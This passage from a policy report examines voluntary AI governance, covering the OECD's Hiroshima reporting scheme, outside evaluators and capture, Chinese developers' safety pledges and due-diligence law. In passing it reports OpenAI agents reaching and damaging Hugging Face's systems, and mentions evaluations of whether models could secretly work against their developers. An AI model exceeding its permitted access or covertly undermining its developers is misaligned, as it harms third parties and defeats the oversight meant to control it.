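The OECD cites both the minerals guidance and the Hiroshima code in its 2026 guidance on AI. The October 2023 code lists 11 actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting publicly on what they can do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. It also says companies should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Unlike the pledges companies sign, it tells them to act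 in line with the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines.

The G7 has no permanent staff, so in 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were applying the code. The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
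- publishing information about AI systems
- governance and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to society

Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes their reports in full. Only organisations based in OECD members, members of the Global Partnership on AI or states that have adopted the OECD's AI Principles can take part. China belongs to none of these groups, so developers based there are not eligible.

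The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and counts 25 for the whole year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent review for the American think tank Brookings, covered 24. Japanese organisations wrote nine of these, American ones seven, and Canadian and German ones two each. The other four came from organisations in Denmark, Israel and Romania and a school in South Korea.

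Of the ten frontier developers, only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025. According to Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Length is only a rough guide to substance, because a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents.

### What reviews of the reports found

Bogen and colleagues read the reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed some of those involved. They found that the open questions had encouraged very different organisations to take part, and that answering them had some internal value because it made staff who rarely worked together exchange information. But the open questions also made the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some answered as developers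 and others as users of AI, and several marked questions as not applicable.

It was also unclear whom the reports were for. Researchers from the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, and the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* lists five audiences they had in mind, among them international bodies and policymakers. A safety researcher is unlikely to learn much from a report that tries to satisfy all five. The organisations also objected when the interviewers suggested scoring or ranking the reports. A ranking might have given them a reason to improve, as the Access to Medicine Index may have done for drug companies.

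The OECD's staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do "not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation that completes the questionnaire and commits to the code may appear, with its logo, under a Hiroshima brand on the OECD's website. The OECD stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, but a customer who sees the logo there may mistake it for one.

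OECD staff who analysed 20 of the reports saw a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency. That reading is generous because the organisations had chosen to take part, although none of them had to publish anything.

### The scheme in late 2026

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or use AI, and it combines tick-boxes with written answers, which should make the reports easier to compare. It also asks about AI agents. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon were among the 50 or more organisations that had pledged to complete it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list that the OECD (2026) published.

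The OECD had received 31 reports by the end of September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged had not yet reported. They have broken no rule, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It has moved the cut-off for its next review from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

The answers about agents are the most useful so far. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. This wider assessment matters most, because OpenAI's agents did their damage in July by reaching Hugging Face's systems. Some organisations may do it without having written it down.

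The questionnaire now overlaps a good deal with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80 per cent of the questions cover matters also addressed in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and that 58 per cent of those questions at least partly match the EU's requirements. Two of its researchers argue in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that a company can therefore reuse its EU paperwork. The overlap makes reporting less work, but it also means the questionnaire adds little for such a company beyond making its answers public.

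Governments and business groups like the scheme. The G7 has gathered 57 countries into a "Friends Group". In October 2026, Japanese and American business leaders urged their governments to base AI risk management on the Hiroshima process, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*. Companies may like the scheme partly because it requires little of them.

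The OECD's scheme is not yet orchestration in the strict sense, because it has no intermediary. The OECD questions the companies directly and publishes their answers, whereas in the minerals case a third party visited the smelter.

### Who could check the developers

Several kinds of organisation could do for AI developers what auditors do for smelters. The table applies the first three conditions to each.

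| Candidate | Does it share the goal? | Can it do the job? | What could it lose by being strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly, since its members are developers | It has excellent technical knowledge | Its members and their fees |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO | Yes, though companies' staff help to write the standards | It is good on procedures but slow | Little |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Yes | They are skilled but few | Access to the models |
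| Audit firms | Only as far as clients and the law require | They are good at checking controls but new to AI models | Fees |
| AI security institutes | Yes, within their governments' priorities | Britain's is strong, and others vary | Developers' cooperation and political support |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum could help the OECD write better questions or pass on warnings about new dangers, but it could hardly tell the public that one of its members was careless.

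The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has an advantage over the others because the Chinese national standards body is a member. ISO's 2023 standard for managing AI lets an outside auditor certify a company's procedures, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in 2025. But the certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk, not that its models are safe. Standards also usually take years to write.

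Outside evaluators come closest to the theory's ideal. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI will give them what it called "deep access", which can include source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. These tests go much deeper than any questionnaire. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the subjects, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

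Audit firms have the staff and professional scepticism that evaluators may lack, and the White House Accord will probably bring them a lot of business. But they would need technical help, and auditors have missed a lot in clothing factories.

The AI security institutes are the bodies most independent of developers because they do not rely on them for money. An international organisation cannot command these government bodies, but it can enlist them. Their main weakness is that developers can usually refuse them access, as several did after the Bletchley summit. On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed an appeal in Paris for independent assessments whose non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Britain and Japan pointed to their institutes' expertise. The announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews'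 *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Capture and the shortage of independent bodies

A checking body is captured when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism, and its staff may hope to work for the developer. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure but not the others.

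The smelter audits were better placed in this respect because the electronics companies that ran the programme were not the ones being inspected. The smelters were their suppliers and wanted their orders. The largest AI developers have no such customers. The nearest equivalent would be for big buyers to act together, as the UN Working Group suggested, and use only models that an approved evaluator had examined.

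The shortage of evaluators makes capture by developers more likely. With only a handful of good evaluators, the OECD would have to keep working with whichever were available, even if they became too friendly with a developer. A developer that disliked one evaluator could also more easily turn to a gentler one. Governments could help new evaluators to start by paying public money into a common fund, so that no developer chose who received it.

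Evaluators' right to publish also needs settling. Dario Amodei has said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a column in India's Financial Express, argues that the rules should be fixed before the first dispute. It proposes that companies may correct errors, an independent security expert decides what is too dangerous to publish, and the published version always includes the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement.

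The OECD could turn rules like these into a standard without a treaty. It could ask every developer in the Hiroshima scheme who checked its answers, who paid for the check and who decided what to publish. It could also assess the evaluators' methods, as it assessed the five minerals programmes. But it normally acts by consensus, so the United States, where half of the frontier developers are based, could block even these steps.

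## Chinese AI developers and norms of Western origin

The United States can block a new OECD standard, but China cannot, because it is not a member. However, four of the ten frontier developers are Chinese, so norms with no influence in China would fail to affect a large part of the industry.

A norm may formally cover a Chinese developer even though no institution can hear complaints about the company. Even if the norm covers the company and an institution can hear complaints, the company or its government may regard the norm as foreign interference.

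| Instrument | Does it cover a Chinese developer? | Who could hear a complaint? | Do the Chinese accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNGPs | Yes, like any other company | No UN body; only the company itself, if it has a procedure | The government does, at least formally |
| OECD Guidelines | When it operates in an adherent state | That state's NCP | The government has not signed up, though it has tolerated local versions |
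| Global Compact | If it joins | The Compact's office, which makes no findings | Hundreds of Chinese companies have joined |

China was a member of the Human Rights Council when it endorsed the UNGPs in 2011, but the Council did so without a vote, so the record shows only that China did not object. Stronger evidence of support came in China's human rights action plan for 2021 to 2025, in which the government encouraged companies to follow the UNGPs and carry out due diligence in their foreign trade and investment. It did not extend this to their domestic operations, where the most sensitive questions about surveillance arise.

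"Western origin" is also a poor description of the UNGPs, though it fits the OECD Guidelines much better. Argentina, India, Nigeria, Norway and Russia sponsored the 2011 resolution. In 2014 China voted to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights, while the United States and the EU members of the Council voted against.

The Global Compact is popular in China partly because it requires little of its members. Chinese members, including large state-owned companies such as Sinopec, promise to uphold freedom of association, but Chinese law recognises only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads. They therefore cannot fully keep that promise at home, and the Compact has not turned companies away for this reason.

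### The case against Shein

The best test of the OECD Guidelines on a company with Chinese roots is a complaint about the online clothing retailer Shein. Two French members of parliament, Dominique Potier and Boris Vallaud, made the complaint in June 2023. They cited a Swiss campaign group's report that people in Shein's suppliers' workshops worked up to 75 hours a week, and Greenpeace tests in which 15 per cent of 47 products exceeded EU limits on hazardous chemicals.

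Shein started in Nanjing and has its headquarters in Singapore, and neither China nor Singapore is an adherent. The French NCP's *SHEIN in France* (2025) explains that the NCP could still take the case because Shein's activities in France were enough to count as operating there. Shein sold and delivered clothes in France, advertised to French customers and ran temporary shops in cities such as Paris and Lyon.

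Shein agreed to take part, and the two sides met for mediation in February 2025 but did not reach a settlement. In September the NCP found that Shein had not observed several parts of the Guidelines, including those on human rights, the environment and consumers. For example, Shein had announced cuts in greenhouse gas emissions measured from 2023, a year in which its emissions had almost doubled. The NCP acknowledged that Shein had published more about its suppliers since the complaint, and attributed this to the procedure.

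Shein gave the NCP documents on its supplier audits on condition that the complainants did not see them. That probably made it easier for the company to cooperate, but Potier and Vallaud could not challenge evidence they had not seen.

Shein disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *Shein* (2025). It said that the process had not always been neutral, because the NCP had consulted only known critics, and that it could not be in breach of European laws that did not yet apply. Both objections have some basis. The NCP had heard from two representatives of the French fashion industry, which competes with Shein. It also discussed EU laws that were not fully in force, though it acknowledged this and suggested that companies prepare for them. But these objections would not justify dismissing the findings on working conditions or emissions.

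Shein complained that the NCP had departed from the neutral mediation that the OECD framework intended, but did not dispute the OECD's authority to judge it. This implies some acceptance of the framework. Shein depends on French shoppers, so it has good reason to take that position. French law had a more immediate effect in 2025, when a Shein company accepted a €40 million fine for misleading customers about discounts and its environmental record.

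Chinese law complicated the case. The NCP found no evidence that Shein had effectively taken account of trade union freedom in its supply chain. It recommended that Shein go "beyond the law" but also told it to follow the Guidelines in China without breaking domestic law. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if an NCP asked it to protect Chinese users' freedom of expression.

### Could an NCP hear a case about DeepSeek?

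The French reasoning would probably cover a Chinese developer that sold subscriptions in France or promoted its chatbot there. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek could make the same argument to an NCP, and it has no shops or parcel deliveries in Europe that would weaken its case.

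The argument is stronger for open-weight models. If a French hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may have no customer, office or server in France. The OECD treats publishing weights as deployment, but it has not said whether publishing them worldwide means operating in every country where someone downloads them.

Such cases are still rare. The OECD reports that five of the 56 complaints that NCPs closed in 2025 (9 per cent) concerned harm in an adherent state by a company based outside the adherents. The share was 5 per cent in 2023 and zero in 2024. The OECD lists China among these companies' home countries for 2025, along with Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Seychelles and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It calls Shein "Chinese-Singaporean", so one company may account for two of the five countries.

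Kenyan data labellers who worked for a Chinese developer would generally have no National Contact Point to complain to, because neither Kenya nor China has one.

### The Chinese minerals guidelines

Chinese companies have also adopted OECD norms without their government signing up to the Guidelines. In December 2015 the China Chamber of Commerce of Metals, Minerals and Chemicals Importers and Exporters, an industry body that works closely with the Commerce Ministry, published due diligence guidelines for mineral supply chains, which the OECD helped to write.

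The chamber adopted the steps in the OECD's minerals guidance and cited the UNGPs. It also went beyond conflict and the worst abuses to cover serious environmental and social misconduct. Companies could therefore follow a Chinese document with a Chinese sponsor and still satisfy much of what their foreign customers wanted.

Child labour in cobalt mining gave them a reason to use it. In January 2016 Amnesty International traced cobalt to the Chinese refiner Huayou from Congolese mines where children worked. Huayou's cobalt ended up in batteries for well-known brands. Later that year the chamber started a cobalt initiative with the OECD's support, and both Huayou and foreign electronics companies joined. Amnesty reported in 2017 that Huayou had improved its checks but still disclosed too little.

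This case is encouraging about legitimacy, but it is weak evidence that conditions in the mines improved. Nobody has shown how much of Huayou's improvement came from the guidelines and how much from the risk of losing customers. That risk probably mattered more, since Huayou's checks were still poor when Amnesty published its report, a month after the guidelines came out.

AI has a possible equivalent of the chamber, but Chinese developers face less pressure from customers. A phone maker could refuse cobalt from a refiner that failed an audit. Many foreign users of Chinese models pay nothing, so the developers would hardly notice if those users left. Foreign companies that pay for Alibaba's cloud services would have more influence.

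### Who signed which AI pledge

Chinese developers have made promises about AI safety under two main texts, one of which is the set of commitments from the Seoul summit. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign these commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

The other set of commitments is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which 17 companies signed in December 2024. The table shows how the two groups of signatories overlap and the grades that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave for safety frameworks in summer 2026.

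| Company | Seoul commitments | First signatories of the Chinese commitments | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | D− |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Not assessed |
| 01.AI | Yes | Yes | Not assessed |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | F |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not assessed |
| ByteDance, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent | No | Yes | Not assessed |

The companies that stayed away from Seoul were not necessarily hostile to it. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one, because some of the wording is identical. Both include red-teaming, publishing models' limits and setting up internal safety teams.

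The Chinese text leaves out the most demanding part, because signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but not to stop if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while the government was trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them. But the Chinese text covers data and infrastructure protection in more detail, and it includes safety measures for open-source releases, which matters because many Chinese companies publish their weights.

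Its backing also differs, because the Industry Alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A pledge that the Alliance drew up around 2020 helped shape binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company has more reason than the Western signatories at Seoul had to think that its promises could later become regulation.

A slightly expanded version of the Alliance's commitments appeared in July 2025, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence may mean little. There is some dispute about whether the new text was a pledge or a plan for future work, and DeepSeek was reportedly among the companies that described that month how they had carried out the original commitments.

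### What they have published on extreme risk

By November 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that had signed at Seoul had published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five of the other 17 signatories had not published theirs either. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed no frameworks from other Chinese companies.

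In summer 2026 Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly higher overall on the Future of Life Institute's index than xAI and Mistral, so the gap is not simply between China and the West. However, all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment.

The most detailed Chinese framework for managing frontier risks comes from outside the ten developers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. They also tested Chinese and foreign models for these risks, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-linked think tank, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine as medium risk, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it kept most results anonymous.

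Chinese developers may have done more in 2026 than their documents commit them to. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, include a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and limits on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi in October. The OECD recommends staged release, although nothing suggests that Z.ai got the idea from the OECD.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, names "catastrophic and existential risks" as one of five main areas of concern. It recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping the option of shutting systems down. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are listed as having contributed to or commented on the report, but none from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot are. The report says that it does not represent the position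 of any company, so its recommendations do not commit Alibaba or the other companies whose staff took part.

### What Chinese law lets a developer promise

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. A developer therefore cannot legally give Chinese users the full freedom of expression described in the Universal Declaration. Under the UNGPs, it should still look for ways to honour the right as far as it can, for example by censoring no more than the rules require or by applying looser limits abroad.

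Privacy raises the same problem. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so a developer cannot credibly promise to refuse a request for users' data. American companies also come under pressure, but Anthropic could publicly refuse the Defense Department, which a Chinese company could hardly do.

Until recently, Chinese law required little on extreme risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says that the new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties for developers. The government is now taking more control over releases. According to The Wire China (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps by stopping public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system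 in which companies freely release models with basic capabilities, officials review frontier models, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

Such a review could do more to keep a dangerous model off the internet than any voluntary pledge. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion, pointed out that Beijing may care more about losing technology than about misuse. A model that never leaves China could still cause a disaster, and foreign evaluators would find it harder to examine. A Chinese developer can also promise foreigners less if officials decide what it may release.

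### Does safety language travel better than human rights language?

Some people who want norms to reach Chinese developers would avoid the language of human rights. The Chinese government often rejects foreign criticism on human rights as interference, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason not to repeat that criticism. The Alliance's commitments fit this view well, since they cover privacy, bias and discrimination without using the words "human rights" and appeared only seven months after the Seoul summit.

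Singer adds that ideas last longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace them to Chinese roots. For example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. China is now building institutions too. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, powerful open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 support Beijing's bid to set the rules.

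But there is good evidence that China and Chinese companies sometimes accept the language of human rights. In February 2025 China signed the Paris summit's statement, which calls for AI that is "human rights based". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records that the United States and Britain did not sign. The minerals chamber cited the UNGPs, and Shein has a human rights policy. Chinese companies seem able to use human rights language when foreign customers expect it and the subject is factories or mines. They are much less likely to use it about censorship or the police.

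Chinese developers have also adopted the language of safety more readily than they have put it into practice, since the three Chinese signatories at Seoul had published no frameworks 18 months later. Chinese and Western companies that promise a "safe" model may mean different things, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can include keeping political content under control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports CAICT's view that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious use. CAICT also gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, though it recommended long-term monitoring.

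The best approach is probably to describe the harm without invoking human rights. In December 2020 researchers found that Alibaba's cloud business had software that could pick out Uyghur faces. Alibaba said that it would not let its technology be used to target particular ethnic groups and that it had removed the ethnic tags. It could do that without accepting a theory of human rights. For pandemics and loss of control, safety is the natural vocabulary, and it gives Chinese and Western developers the most to agree on.

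Dropping human rights altogether, however, would also remove provisions on remedy and on consulting the people a model affects, which the Alliance's commitments lack. Chinese developers would agree to such a norm more easily, but it would offer nothing to a worker whom a biased model had rejected.

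## Soft law alongside treaties and binding law

China encourages its companies to follow the UNGPs abroad, and it also takes part in UN talks on a binding treaty about the same subject. Many governments use soft and binding law side by side, and people make three main claims about how company norms affect binding rules:

- They complement binding rules by dealing with matters that the law leaves out or leaves vague.
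- They prepare the way for binding rules, because legislators and judges later adopt them.
- They displace binding rules, because people see less need for a law once companies have made promises.

A norm could do all three in different countries, or in the same country at different times.

### Due diligence becomes law in France and Germany

The claim that soft law prepares the way for binding law rests on the premises that the norm is precise enough for legislators to copy, that some companies show it is workable, and that governments have a reason to stop relying on voluntary compliance. Human rights due diligence is the best test of this claim, because the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) defined it in 2011 and several governments have since made it compulsory.

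France passed its law in 2017, after more than three years of argument that began with the Rana Plaza disaster. Dominique Potier, who later complained to the French NCP about Shein, guided the bill through the National Assembly. The law applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Campaigners can ask a court to order a company to comply, and victims can claim compensation for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

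The law originally included fines, but France's Constitutional Council removed them because it thought the duties too vague to justify punishing anyone. Broad wording helped governments agree on the UNGPs, but it can make a norm harder to enforce once it becomes law. AI norms that call for "appropriate" measures from developers could run into the same problem.

Germany relied on soft law first and legislated after too few companies followed it. In 2016 the government said that at least half of companies with more than 500 employees should be carrying out due diligence by 2020, and that it would consider legislation if they were not. It estimated from a survey that between 13 and 17 per cent were doing so, and parliament passed a law in 2021. The law has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024. A federal office can fine large companies up to 2 per cent of worldwide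 turnover, but the law gives victims no new right to compensation. In 2025 a new government proposed to drop the reporting duty and fine only serious violations.

This is good evidence that voluntary norms can prepare the way for binding law, although this one did so mainly because it failed. The government had set a target, measured the result and warned companies what might follow. The governments at the AI Seoul Summit set a deadline for safety frameworks but gave no such warning.

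### The EU directive after its narrowing

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires every member state to pass a due diligence law. The directive draws on the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines. It originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €450 million, according to *EU Sustainability Reporting Revamp* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

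The EU narrowed the directive before any company had to comply. Under amendments in force since March 2026, it covers an EU company only if the company has more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Pared Back ESG Rules In The Omnibus* (2026) adds that the company must exceed both figures for two consecutive years. The directive covers a non-EU company if its turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion, however many people it employs. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to change their laws, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026), and companies have another year to comply.

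The EU also dropped its common rules on civil liability, so victims' chances of suing will depend on national law. In *By Invitation Only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) criticised how the changes were made. They found that the European Commission had relied on a few closed-door consultations in which large companies and American interests were over-represented.

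The table applies the current thresholds to the ten frontier developers. The thresholds apply to a whole corporate group, so Google DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet.

| Developer | Test | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta | EU turnover above €1.5 billion | Yes, by a wide margin |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | The same | Probably, by the time the rules apply |
| Alibaba Cloud | The same | Probably, because of Alibaba's online shopping business |
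| xAI | The same | Unclear, since it depends on SpaceX's European sales |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | The same | Almost certainly not |
| Mistral | More than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion | No |

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so it would pass the threshold if 5 or 6 per cent of that came from the EU. Mistral, the only European developer, is too small. The French law covers none of the ten, and the German law probably covers only Google.

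Even for the companies it covers, the directive leaves out how customers use AI models. It applies to a developer's own operations and its suppliers, including firms that label data, but on the customer side it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products. Google would therefore have to look into the treatment of its data labellers, but not into what a police force does with its model. The UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines expect it to look into both.

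### Dutch judges and the Shell case

Judges can also give soft law legal force without a new statute. In May 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, including the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. Dutch law has an "unwritten standard of care", a general duty to behave towards others as society considers proper. According to an article in *Retos de la transición energética*, a Spanish journal's special issue on the energy transition, the court interpreted this duty in light of the rights to life and to private and family life. The court also used the UNGPs to decide what society expected of Shell, and considered it irrelevant whether Shell had endorsed them.

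Ruggie's reliance on social expectation, which philosophers had criticised, made the UNGPs unusually easy for Dutch judges to use. Dutch courts have to ask what society expects in such cases, and the UNGPs contain an answer that the Human Rights Council endorsed.

In November 2024 an appeals court annulled the order. The judges agreed that oil and gas companies have a duty of care to combat dangerous climate change, according to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. But they did not impose a figure because scientists disagreed on what percentage a single company should cut its emissions by, according to TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell*. The article also reports their view that an order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could stop trading in other companies' fuel and competitors would take over the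 trade.

Milieudefensie, the Dutch environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Supreme Court. At a hearing in May 2026, Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Milieudefensie expects a ruling in the first half of 2027, while Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) says it could come as late as the third quarter. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) also reports that the group filed a second case in April 2026 to stop Shell drilling new oil and gas fields.

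A Paris court has since taken a different view of customers' emissions. In a case where campaigners relied on the 2017 law, it ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas it sells, according to *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026). Milieudefensie says in *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'* (Duurzaam Ondernemen) that the court rejected TotalEnergies's arguments that it had no influence over these emissions and that an order would achieve nothing. Milieudefensie is using similar reasoning against Shell, so it has an interest in reading the judgment broadly.

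Someone who asked a court to limit a developer's catastrophic risk would face both Dutch objections. Experts have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk for one company, and the developer would argue that a rival would release a similar model anyway. A court could avoid the first problem by ordering precautions, such as outside testing or better isolation, that don't require it to set a percentage.

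The objection about rivals is also weaker for accidents than for sales. If Shell sells less oil, another company may sell more, but if OpenAI had isolated its agents properly in July 2026, no competitor's agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead. Such a case would probably have to concern harm in the Netherlands, since none of the ten developers has its headquarters there.

### Twelve years of UN treaty talks

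The UNGPs have done much less to help bring about a treaty. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution, drafted by Ecuador and South Africa, to start negotiating one. The treaty would oblige governments to regulate companies and give victims access to courts. The American delegate objected that the talks would threaten the UNGPs, which governments had barely begun to apply.

Governments have since met every year and discussed five drafts, the last of them in 2023, according to the timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*. At their twelfth session, in October 2026, they agreed only on a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027. taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, a German newspaper's report on the session, describes the main disputes:

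- which companies the treaty should cover
- whether victims may sue where a company has its headquarters as well as where the harm happened
- whether the treaty should expressly cover environmental damage, which Qatar and Saudi Arabia oppose
- whether investment treaties should prevail when they conflict with it

China, South Africa and the Gulf states want the treaty to cover only transnational companies. China and the Gulf states hope to protect their state-owned firms, taz reports. The EU, Britain and Brazil want it to cover all companies. The United States has left the talks, and the EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate. These positions are discouraging for a treaty on AI, which would need both the United States and China.

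National laws have moved faster. In 2025 and 2026 nine countries, including South Korea, Brazil, India and Switzerland, started work on laws that would require companies to respect human rights in their supply chains. According to the taz report, the voluntary guidelines led to some of the earlier national laws. A government can pass such a law without waiting for rival countries, but it can also weaken the law if it worries about competing with them, as happened with the EU directive.

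### Do voluntary rules head off regulation?

The displacement claim also holds only if people who would otherwise demand a law hear of the voluntary rule and conclude that the problem is under control, if governments drop or weaken the law as a result, and if the voluntary rule achieves less than the law would have.

Experimental evidence supports the early steps. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

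Other researchers could not fully reproduce this result. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. In the other, learning about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees slightly increased support for regulation, by about 3 points out of 100. Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effect for these insecticides.

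The Walmart experiment also suggests why the results vary. Participants who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, a belief associated with more support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test with a whole industry taking part, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points.

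Voluntary rules therefore probably do little to change public opinion about regulation. But Kim and colleagues did not test activists or officials, and in AI the views of a few hundred officials may matter more than the public's. The condition that Malhotra and colleagues found most important also applies to AI, because ten companies can join a pledge far more easily than thousands can. For example, all five American frontier developers signed the White House Accord.

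In the model that the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad present in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but delays public regulation. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because AI models change so quickly.

This evidence concerns programmes that companies adopt themselves, so it applies more to safety frameworks and pledges than to the UNGPs. The UNGPs are harder to use as an excuse for inaction because they cover states' duty to regulate as well as companies' responsibility to respect rights. The example of the EU directive also suggests that companies have little need for a voluntary substitute for a law they dislike if they can lobby legislators directly.

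### The EU's code of practice

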